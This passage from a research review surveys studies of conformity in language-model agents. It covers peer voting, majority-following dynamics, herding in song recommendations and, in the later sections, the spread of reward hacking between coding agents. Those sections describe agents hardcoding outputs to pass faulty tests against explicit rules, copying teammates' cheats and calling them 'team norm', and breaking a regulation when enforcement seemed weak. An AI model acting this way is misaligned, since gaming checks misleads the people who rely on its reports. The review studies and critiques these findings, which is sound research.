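Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. Naming the ballot hardly changed GPT-5.1's conformity rate, but the rate rose substantially when the vote counted in a performance review. Lasting relationships raised the rate in four models, including GPT-5.1. The rate for Llama 3.1 70B could not rise further because it already followed its peers every time in a named ballot. Only Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of the four changes, so five of the six models showed some normative conformity.

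The word "Banana" appears in the peers' answers equally often whether the ballot is named or secret, so copying does not explain this result. The peers are also equally well informed in both cases, so something in the social description changed the vote.

It is less clear why conformity was higher on named ballots than on secret ones. Every ballot was described as one or the other, so the promise of secrecy may have lowered conformity instead of the names raising it. "Secret ballot" comes close to an invitation to vote as one likes. The mention of a performance review is also a strong hint. The prompt never says that agreement earns a better review, but a model trained on a lot of writing about offices can predict what a nervous employee would do and write that. The effect on the vote would be the same, although the model would be portraying a wish for approval and need not have one. Bito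 and colleagues also did not include a version that listed the other fruit without attributing the choices to anyone, so a large part of their raw conformity rates may come from the repeated text alone. Only the differences between conditions avoid this problem.

They also tested whether a speaker's social standing affected conformity. Four of the six models followed a speaker more readily after reading an invented record in which the group had repeatedly backed that speaker's proposals. When a newcomer shared only a shirt colour with the popular speaker, three models conformed more, one conformed less and two never conformed. The shirt results are too mixed to support a firm conclusion.

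### What the activations can show

Bito and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 70B to see whether the two kinds of conformity differ there. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers recorded these just before the model began its answer and, at each layer *l*, took the difference between two versions of the prompt:

Δ*h*(*l*) = activations with the added condition − activations without it

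This gave one vector for the named ballot compared with the secret one, and another for informed peers compared with uninformed ones. They measured the two vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 when both point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers, where the model prepares the same kind of output in both cases.

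The early difference may reflect only the wording. One pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots and names, the other in a sentence about walls and lighting, and sentences on different subjects will produce different activations whether or not they affect conformity. A fairer test would include pairs of sentences that differ just as much but do not affect the vote. It could also compare runs of the same prompt in which the model did and did not conform. Bito and colleagues' findings are compatible with two mechanisms, but a single mechanism would probably produce much the same results.

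Changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes is a stronger test. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) ran this test on deference to verified sources. Removing a direction associated with authority cut compliance with wrong sources by 14.6 to 52.8 points in four of the five model families, while removing the direction for the model's general assistant persona had little effect. Nobody has yet reported a similar test for a peer's approval.

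Another approach is to test whether a model that gives in to its peers still works out the right answer. Ni and Zou (*Silent Dissent*, 2026) asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Three scripted peers answered "Rome". The middle step, "Spain", appeared nowhere in the conversation, so any trace of it had to come from the model. Ni and Zou searched for it with a tool that translates activations partway through the model into the words it is ready to produce.

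In agents that had given in, the correct intermediate step ranked among the top 100 words more often than a control word did. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5 4B, 22 in Qwen3.6 27B, 24 in Gemma 4 E4B and 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Ni and Zou decline to call this a belief. It does not necessarily show private disagreement, because a model that merely copied its peers' answer could also still compute the right one internally.

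A further experiment favours the explanation that models respond to repeated text rather than to peers. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own earlier answer from the conversation, Qwen3.5 4B gave in on 89 percent of questions, up from 8 percent. Its apparent firmness had depended on seeing that answer. Llama's rate fell from 90 to 71 percent, so the effect is not general. The experiment does show that a model's own words are part of the prompt and compete with the peers' words to influence its answer.

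### Public support for a policy the agents reject

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each believes the others accept it. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tried to reproduce it with eight models in 100 scenarios. In one, a neighbourhood association considers phasing out petrol-powered leaf blowers. Each group has 20 agents. The prompt gives 16 of them reasons to oppose the policy and tells the other four to support it. The agents state their views privately, then hold two rounds of discussion with eight randomly chosen speakers in each.

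Between 64 and 94 percent of the opponents who spoke did not oppose the policy in public. Two lines in their prompt encouraged this. One stated that everybody else seemed to agree, and the other gave them the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". YS removed each line separately, then both together.

| Model | Rate with full prompt | Change without "others agree" (points) | Change without "fitting in" (points) | Rate without either |
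|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | −1.5 | −11.8 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +18.4 | +10.9 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6% | −4.8 | −9.3 | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | −2.8 | −21.7 | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | −10.2 | −17.1 | 70.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9% | −1.8 | −8.4 | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | −17.2 | −36.7 | 52.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 93.7% | −1.7 | −0.1 | 91.6% |

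Removing the line about the others lowered conformity by an average of 2.7 points, and removing the line about the goal lowered it by 11.8. (The paper's text gives slightly larger drops than its table.) DeepSeek makes both average drops smaller, because its rate rose by 18 points without the first line and by 11 without the second. Among the other seven models, the average drops were 5.7 and 15.0 points. Removing the goal eliminated well over a third of Llama's conformity but almost none of Kimi's. With neither line present, conformity still ranged from 52 to 92 percent.

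YS concludes that the conformity emerges from the interaction and not from instructions. It is mostly right about instructions, since no remaining line tells the agents to fit in. But its evidence doesn't establish that the interaction is the cause. The shortest prompt still describes who has endorsed the policy, in scenarios written to make dissent socially risky, and the four supporters are still told to speak up for it. YS also didn't test an opponent making a public statement without any peers, so the restraint may come from the public setting, or from a habit of polite hedging that the models learned in post-training.

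The scoring makes this problem worse. A program searched each remark for keywords such as "oppose" and "reasonable" and counted it as conforming if it matched none of them, so a bland remark was scored the same as praise for the policy. However, human raters who checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's scenarios found more conformity than the program did (70.1 versus 57.8 percent), so the keywords did not inflate the figure for that model.

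Misjudging the group's opinion is at best part of why the agents stay quiet. After the discussion, GPT-4o's agents guessed on average that 49 percent of the group privately opposed the policy, when the true figure was 80 percent. If this mistake kept them quiet, correcting it should lead them to speak up. YS then had one agent voice its doubts openly and counted how often public opposition rose by more than 30 points. This happened in 48 percent of GPT-4o's scenarios, 26 percent of Qwen's and at most 15 percent of any other model's. When the dissenter instead announced an anonymous poll showing 80 percent opposition, it happened in only 25 percent of GPT-4o's scenarios.

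### Private decisions and neutral comments

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) has two controls that YS lacks. Its agents form their own private decisions instead of receiving them, and in one condition they see neutral comments from peers. Nine models judged 480 workplace cases, such as whether a bank should let a suspicious transfer proceed, block it or send it for review. Averaged over the models, 75 percent of private decisions were right. Accuracy was almost unchanged after neutral comments (74 percent), but it fell to 54 percent after comments that hinted at a wrong group view without stating it, and to 52 percent after open recommendations.

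This is further evidence against copying as the explanation, because the hints contained no vote to copy. However, a comment that hints at a group's view may also contain an argument for it, and Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate social influence from persuasion.

Agents can also accept a false claim in private without endorsing it in public, the reverse of conforming in public while disagreeing in private. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a few attackers pushed a false claim in a group discussion. Agents that still gave the true answer in private endorsed the false claim in only 2.3 percent of their turns, while agents that had switched to the false answer in private hedged or ignored the claim in 58 percent of theirs.

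The agents' own explanations don't establish whether they respond to peers or only to repeated text. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), a Claude Opus agent said off the record that it had changed its public position because of "reputational stakes", but the scenario had supplied those stakes. When Hu and Qu asked their models to justify answers that had changed with no speaker present, the models cited the content of the question in 95 percent of the explanations and acknowledged what had happened in 1.4 percent.

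### How far the three designs agree

Hu and Qu's result does not contradict that of Bito and colleagues, because the two experiments test different things. The speakers in Hu and Qu's experiment are little more than labels. They do not watch the model, will not meet it again and have no say in its future. Bito and colleagues vary exactly these features. An audience can therefore change the model's vote even if speaker labels add nothing to the effect of repeated text.

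Together, these studies are good evidence that models respond to both peers and repeated text. When small models answer factual questions, most of the measured conformity is a response to an asserted answer, so a conformity rate alone is weak evidence of social influence if the study has no version without a speaker. On a question with no right answer, several larger models also respond to who will see the vote and what may follow from it. The size of this effect on factual questions is unknown. YS adds weaker support. Its agents often keep an assigned opinion out of their public remarks even when they aren't told to fit in, but it is unclear whether the other agents cause this.

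One experiment could combine the missing controls. It would ask current frontier models the same questions while varying whether the wrong answer is attributed to peers or to no one, and whether the model's reply is public, private or unspecified. If models only weigh asserted answers as evidence, making replies public should not affect conformity in either case. If they also seek approval, it should increase conformity only when the wrong answer is attributed to peers.

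## How agreement spreads through groups of interacting agents

An experiment with scripted peers measures only how much one model changes its answers. In a group of live agents, each answer becomes part of what the others read next, so a weak pull toward the majority can build up over many exchanges until everyone agrees, or it can fade. The outcome depends on how strong the pull is, how many agents there are, and how much of the group each agent can see.

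### A reward for matching

The naming game is a simple model of how a group settles on a shared word without a leader or a vote. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. Each step works like this:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
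3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The program adds both choices and the result to each agent's memory, which holds its last five interactions.

The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points and doesn't mention a group, so the agent can't set out to conform to one.

If *p* is the chance that the partner picks a certain letter, choosing that letter earns on average

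expected points = 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50

At the start, when all ten letters are equally likely, an agent loses an average of 35 points per interaction. Its best choice is always the letter its partner is most likely to use, which it can only guess from what recent partners did.

With all four models tested, the group ended up using a single letter. Agreement took about 15 rounds or less with three of the models and longer with Llama 2 70B. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

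In a two-letter version of the naming game, Llama 3.1 70B agents kept their letter 99.4 percent of the time if their first interaction was a match and switched 97.3 percent of the time if it was a mismatch. This is close to the behavior the payoff rewards. The game is therefore good evidence that matching in pairs can produce a group-wide convention, but weak evidence that models conform when they have nothing to gain. Researchers also dispute whether the models recall the game from published papers.

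Groups favored some letters even when single agents had no preference. When choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8 percent of the time on its first move and 56.3 percent by the third interaction. The increase came from how the model responded to its memory. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, the agent chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Ashery and colleagues call the result collective bias, and testing one agent with an empty memory would not reveal it.

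### Following the majority for no reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested conformity without a payoff in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The prompt lists "all your friends" under random names, each with the opinion they support, and asks the agent which opinion it wants to support. The opinions are meaningless letters. The agents have no memory, no points to earn and no goal beyond answering, so their conformity is unprompted in a much stronger sense than in the naming game.

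Each group starts evenly split, and the program updates one randomly chosen agent at a time. If *N*₊ agents support one letter and *N*₋ the other, the group's average opinion is

*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) ÷ *N*

An even split gives *m* = 0, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. The chance that an updating agent picks the first letter is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

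| Majority force *β* | Chance of joining a 60–40 majority | Chance of joining an 80–20 majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% |

A small majority grows when *β* is above 1, because it attracts more than its current share of the agents who update, and dissolves when *β* is below 1, because it attracts less. At *β* = 1, a 60–40 majority attracts about 60 percent of those agents, so it barely changes.

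Full agreement requires a larger *β*, because a few agents keep breaking away. In a unanimous group, an updating agent dissents with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* produces roughly *N* × *e*^(−2*β*) dissenters per round. That number falls below one only when

*β* > ½ ln *N*

The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved steadily toward full agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model tested follows the same law. The preprint reports one exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

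The majority's letter also appears most often in the prompt, so part of *β* may be a response to repeated text. De Marzo and colleagues found that rewording the prompt hardly changed the behavior of the most advanced models, but the list described people or friends in every version.

### When a group is too large to agree

For most models, the majority force weakens as the group grows. Beyond a critical size, it falls below the threshold for full agreement, and the expected time to reach agreement then rises exponentially. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

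One demonstration started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and split any group that failed to agree into its disagreeing factions. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to reach agreement.

The critical group size rises steeply with a model's MMLU score. The newest model tested dates from June 2024, so today's models may well reach agreement in much larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues compare these critical sizes with the roughly 200 stable relationships that people can supposedly maintain, but the comparison is loose because, as Öz points out, people coordinate through language, relationships and institutions, while these agents only read a list of choices.

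*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a reanalysis, attributes the limit to perception. An agent can easily see that 75 of 100 entries are the same, but a narrow majority becomes harder to detect as the list gets longer. In the reanalysis, agents followed a 75–25 majority every time at every group size, and only their response to narrow majorities weakened as groups grew. If that is right, a single *β* can't describe large groups, because once *β* is below 1 the formula gives at most a 73 percent chance of joining a 75–25 majority.

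De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and found no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks as lists grew longer. They concluded that the decline comes from the social side of the prompt. Both findings could be true, since a model that counts correctly when asked to count may not count when asked only for an opinion.

### Large groups whose members see only their partners

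Group size has a very different effect when agents can't see the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) reused the naming game with the same payoffs and five-interaction memory, but had agents choose between two words instead of ten letters. They tested eleven socially loaded pairs, such as "her" and "his", on models from Alibaba, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta.

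Flint and colleagues simulated large groups without calling a model for every move, which would have been too expensive. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five interactions can have only 1,365 different memories, so they recorded each model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then drew the simulated agents' choices from these probabilities. Smaller groups that did call a model for every move gave closely matching results.

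In every combination of model and word pair, larger groups became more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that agreed on "African" rose as follows:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches early on can lead the agents to agree on either word. In a large group, chance averages out, and the outcome depends on small differences in how the model responds to its memories. Above a threshold size, every group that agrees settles on the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups never agreed on a word for two of the pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more".

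Groups sometimes settle on a different word from the one that single agents prefer. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o and Llama groups of 24 converged on "his" while Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", even though single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

The results suggest that the size limit in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments comes from making each agent read about everyone. A naming-game prompt stays the same short length at any group size, so a weak majority never becomes hard to spot in a long list. The reward for matching probably also helps agents agree, and no experiment has separated its effect from that of the shorter prompt.

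### Groups stuck on a view their members don't favour

Agents usually have some preference between real opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this to the formula as a bias *h*:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

The bias *h* is on the same scale as the group's average opinion, so a bias of 0.1 has the same effect as a 55–45 majority for the preferred side. The formula was fitted to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as social justice and environmental policy.

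Suppose *β* is 2 and everyone in the group supports the option that the model doesn't prefer. With *h* = 0.1, an updating agent switches less than 3 percent of the time, and the group settles with about 96 percent of its members still supporting that option. With *h* = 0.5, an updating agent switches 12 percent of the time. Each switch weakens the majority and makes the next agent more likely to switch, until the majority collapses.

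The simulations matched this account. De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 70 percent of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended there and others moved to self-identification. When 90 percent did, nearly every run stayed with biological sex classification. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always returned to self-identification. Gemma groups also always returned to renewable energy when the alternative was fossil fuels.

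The fitted formula predicts that a group could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula on 20 pairs per model by starting groups with a 95–5 majority against the model's preference. It correctly predicted on which pairs groups would stay stuck and on which they would recover.

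The researchers conclude that individually aligned agents can settle into collectively misaligned states. This holds under the paper's definition, which counts a group as misaligned when it supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even split, whether or not that opinion is harmful. The researchers also gave the stuck groups their initial majority, so the experiments are stronger evidence that conformity can preserve a bad starting point than that it creates one.

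### How many stubborn agents it takes

A stubborn minority can change a group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, then removed them. With 35 stubborn agents, the Gemma group switched to biological sex classification and stayed there after they were removed, although no agent remembered them. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they were present. The 35 agents made up about two-fifths of the combined group of 85, though the paper's abstract describes the tipping points as involving "small numbers of adversarial agents".

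In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues let a group of agents settle on one of two letters, then introduced agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to switch the whole group ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 70B, about one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent for Llama 2 70B. Comparable experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25 percent.

Most of this range comes from collective bias. A few stubborn agents can overturn the letter that the model tends to abandon anyway, but replacing the favoured letter takes many more. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents. A single critical percentage for language models would therefore mean little, because it depends on the model and on which letter is being replaced.

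### Recommending songs

In the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, people in several separate online markets chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, a task that leaves more room for judgment than choosing between two options. In markets where people could see how often others had downloaded each song, songs that led early kept gaining downloads, and different songs became hits in different markets.

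Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design in October 2026 with 13 models and 168,480 agents. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from training. Each agent had a short persona with a favourite genre, chose four songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Agents took turns in one of three settings:

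- **Independent.** The agent sees no information about others' choices. Each model had one such world, with 1,440 agents.
- **Weak influence.** The agent sees how many recommendations each song has, with the titles in random order. Each model had eight separate worlds of 720 agents.
- **Strong influence.** The agent sees the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top. Each model again had eight worlds of 720 agents.

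The experiment avoids the problem of repeated text because every title appears once in the list, however popular it is, and only the number beside it changes. Nobody rewarded the agents for agreeing, and later agents could not see who had recommended what.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world's recommendations had drifted from the independent ones:

*D* = Σ *p*(song) × log[*p*(song) ÷ *p*_ind(song)]

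where *p* is a song's share of all recommendations in that world and *p*_ind is its share in the independent world. *D* is zero when the shares are identical. All 13 models drifted in both influence settings. On average, *D* was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

Models without reasoning training drifted 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5's drift was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B drifted more than eight times as far as people did. Hits also differed between parallel worlds of the same model. This variation was more than twice as large for non-reasoning models as for people, and only slightly larger for reasoning models than for people.

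The choices of the first 30 agents show how much depended on luck. The table gives correlations under strong influence.

| Population | Final popularity and independent appeal | First 30 agents' choices and later choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Gemma's later agents ranked the songs almost exactly as the early agents had, regardless of what the songs were like. When influence was weak, people's later choices followed the songs' appeal much more closely than they followed the first 30 people's choices (0.74 against 0.32). In 12 of the 13 models, the early agents' choices still predicted later choices better than the songs' appeal did.

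In 15 of the 16 human markets, people corrected earlier mistakes, and their choices matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. Among the models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Reasoning models drifted less but did not reliably recover.

It is hard to tell whether reasoning itself protects a group, because the reasoning models also averaged 32.0 on a composite index of ability, compared with 11.4 for the others, and models with higher scores drifted less under strong influence (correlation −0.85). Two reasoning models with the same low score of 19 provide conflicting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 drifted less under strong influence than every non-reasoning model, including two with higher scores, but GPT-5 nano did not.

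The comparison with people is even rougher, because people listened to songs and downloaded as many as they liked, whereas agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick twelve, drift and unpredictability both fell, though the main patterns remained. But people were also much more biased toward songs at the top of the list than most models were, so some of the human herding under strong influence was probably a response to position instead of popularity. The gap between models and people in that setting may therefore be larger than it looks.

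### Majorities that argue their case

The agents in these experiments exchange only letters, opinions or counts. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested groups in which agents explain themselves and another agent makes the final decision.

In the first of two experiments, from March 2026, seven "fast" agents drew on popular news outlets and three "deep" agents checked specialist sources. The story they discussed was false, but it had prominent sources and high view counts. After five rounds of discussion, a summary agent declared it true in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the majority. However, in every run the false side had both the seven agents and the more authoritative-looking sources. Without runs in which the numbers were equal or reversed, the sources could just as well be the cause.

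The other experiment does vary the majority. In its scenario, a new phone overheats, and a moderator must choose between slowing its processor and repairing a software bug. Analysts who have read customer reviews favour slowing the processor, while engineers who have examined the logs favour the repair, the correct choice. Huang and colleagues ran each of four conditions four times, with a moderator whose prompt initially favoured one plan.

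| Majority of seven | Moderator's initial plan | Moderator's outputs that backed the majority | Runs in which the final choice differed from the initial plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts (wrong) | Wrong | 66.6% | Not stated |
| Engineers (right) | Wrong | 72.5% | 3 of 4 |
| Analysts (wrong) | Right | 50% | 4 of 4 |
| Engineers (right) | Right | 97.5% | 0 of 4 |

(The percentages don't fit the 16 outputs per condition that the paper describes, so they are best read as approximate.)

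Huang and colleagues count both the second and third rows as signs of conformity. But in the second row, the moderator gave up a wrong plan for a right one after hearing from seven engineers with better evidence, as a good moderator should. Only the four runs in the third row show a majority pulling the moderator away from the right answer.

The table also suggests that the arguments mattered. When the majority and the moderator's initial plan agreed, the moderator backed them almost every time if they were right, but only two-thirds of the time if they were wrong. Three engineers could evidently win some support against seven analysts and the moderator's own initial plan, which would not happen if the moderator simply followed the majority.

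## How agents copy a teammate's rule-breaking

In the experiments so far, following the group broke no rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the peers' example conflicted with an explicit instruction in the agent's own prompt. The study comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check without doing the work the check is meant to verify.

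### A rule, a faulty test and a shared record

The tasks come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a set of programming problems built to measure cheating. Each problem has a faulty test that a correct program fails, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking the rules. Vaid's prompt forbids this in every condition. It also lets the agent stop instead and explain why the task can't be completed.

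In the team experiments, each agent can open a record of the code its teammates submitted in the previous round, with each submission usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". According to the prompt, a submission is accepted when it passes the visible tests. This conflicts with the rule, because no honest program can pass all the visible tests.

An explicit rule can greatly reduce cheating by a model with no teammates. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of one set of impossible tasks under loose instructions, and on 1 percent when told to stop and report faulty tests. But OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33 percent when given the same strict instructions, and GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of a more realistic set under similarly strict ones.

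In Vaid's main team experiment, teams of 4 and 16 agents worked on 17 problems over three rounds. All the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that rarely cheats when it works on these tasks alone. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent of the agents cheated. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

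That gap probably overstates the effect of the example. The cheats came from live teammates working on the same problem, so on problems where the model tends to cheat, agents were both more likely to see a cheat and more likely to cheat anyway. This could also explain why agents that saw only honest work cheated so much less than agents that saw nothing. In later experiments, Vaid planted a real cheater's code in the record and changed one feature at a time. Nearly every agent still copied a cheat labelled as accepted, so the example does cause cheating, even if the 4 percent baseline is biased.

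### Accepted, rejected or unlabelled

Most agents also copied the planted cheat when the record labelled it rejected. They may have taken the label for a mistake. According to the prompt, code that passes the visible tests is accepted, and agents can run those tests and see that the "rejected" code passes.

Vaid at first removed both the label and the sentence about acceptance in the no-label condition, and had to separate the two changes in a later experiment. The paper concludes that one label from an automated check was enough to make the cheating spread. But labels can't be the whole cause, because agents copied unlabelled cheats often enough for a teammate's warning to make a measurable difference.

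A rejection influenced agents more when it came from a reviewer. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected nearly every cheat. Of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat, 34 percent cheated themselves. Vaid presents this as a sign that rejection gives little protection. However, in the team experiment, 33 percent of agents had cheated with no example to copy. The comparison across experiments is rough, but the reviewer's rejection may have cancelled most of the example's influence.

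Vaid also tested adding one line to the record, below the accepted cheat, reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the agent responsible had been penalized. This reduced copying.

### Permission or method

There are two explanations for why an agent breaks a rule after seeing a teammate break it. On the permission explanation, the agent takes the record as a sign of what the group tolerates and concludes that nobody enforces the rule. On the method explanation, the record only gives the agent a way past the test, which it would use no matter who had written it. The second is related to copying repeated text, except that the agent has to recognise that the code is useful.

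The best evidence for the method explanation comes from Vaid's first experiment, in which 720 agents worked alone. Some saw a working cheat as a snippet with no author, and others saw it as a teammate's accepted submission. Naming a teammate as the source made no difference. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the same explanation because a rejection withdraws permission but leaves the code intact.

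However, lacking a method can't explain why these agents normally don't cheat, because a third of them cheated in the first round with no code to copy. The audit line also changed their behavior even though they could still see the whole method, which the method explanation doesn't predict.

The audit line mentions a penalty as well as a reversal, so it may have worked by deterrence. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested the two signals separately in a different setting. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under an environmental regulation that made the lawful suppliers much more expensive. When the prompt mentioned a weakly enforced fine, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12 to 80 percent. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but by a smaller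 amount, and the drop was statistically reliable in only two models.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, came closer to isolating the effect of permission. They put three agents of the same model in a team with a scripted fourth member and gave each agent a different impossible task, so the agents had no solution to copy. The fourth member either admitted in the team chat that it had cheated, said that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. The researchers randomly assigned 420 teams to these conditions.

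When the teammate was silent, 62.9 percent of agents cheated, compared with 66.2 percent after the admission and 55.7 percent after the honest message. The honest message had the larger effect even though it contained no method for cheating, which fits the permission explanation. But it also gave agents useful information, because it showed that reporting the problem was an acceptable way to finish. The admission is harder to interpret because it contained both the name of the technique and the claim that everyone does it.

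When the teammate admitted to cheating, 13.7 percent of the agents that cheated described it as normal practice, compared with 3.4 percent when the teammate was silent. One agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites". Such remarks show that these agents picked up a justification along with the behavior, but they don't prove that the norm caused the cheating.

Justifications may also make other agents more likely to copy a cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) passed code along chains of six agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's passing submissions. Along one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments defending the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive. When shown ten submissions, Qwen3 235B copied the original version of this cheat 15.6 percent of the time and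 the version from the end of the chain 87.1 percent. Later agents had also worked the cheat into more normal-looking code, so the increase can't be attributed to the comments alone.

The two explanations are compatible, and each accounts for something the other does not. In Vaid's experiments, the verdict attached to the code seems to matter more than who wrote it. Agents therefore seem to copy rule-breaking more because they expect the system to allow it than because they want to fit in with teammates.

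### New tasks and larger groups

Vaid next tested whether agents keep cheating once the example is gone. Agents solved one problem while shown either an accepted cheat or an empty record, then worked on a new problem with an empty record. On the new problem, 70 percent of those that had seen the cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of the others.

The second figure is close to the 33 percent found in the first team experiment, so the earlier cheat roughly doubled the usual rate. It may not have changed the agent permanently, because when the second problem follows in the same conversation, the first cheat and the agent's own version of it are still in the prompt.

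Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so the 44 percent may include a few that would have cheated anyway.

In the clustered networks, each agent had six neighbours on a grid. If cheating spreads from one agent by one step per round, it can reach at most 6 others in the first round and 60 by the fourth (6 + 12 + 18 + 24). Because the layout limits the total number of cheaters, comparing neighbours with other agents is more informative than counting that total.

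Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat should grow along a chain. Suppose each agent sees *k* passing submissions, and a small share *x* of them are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is then about *kx*. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability *θ*, and an agent that sees none solves the task honestly with probability *u*, the share of cheats among the next agent's passing submissions is about

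*x*(next) = (*kθ* ÷ *u*) × *x*

The cheat spreads when *kθ* ÷ *u* is above 1, where *k* is the number of submissions, *θ* is the chance of copying, and *u* is the share of tasks that agents solve honestly. With five submissions and a 10 percent chance of copying, the cheat dies out if agents solve 80 percent of tasks honestly (a ratio of 0.63) and spreads if they solve only 25 percent (a ratio of 2.0). Hard tasks are the most vulnerable because fewer honest solutions dilute the cheats.

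No honest program can pass the faulty tests in Vaid's tasks, so *u* is zero and every accepted submission is a cheat. Such tasks favour the spread of cheating about as much as any task could. When Hu and colleagues had an agent combine several candidates into a final submission, cheating almost disappeared if at least one honest candidate had also passed. The 94 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, where an agent can usually find an honest example that succeeded.

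### Which models copy

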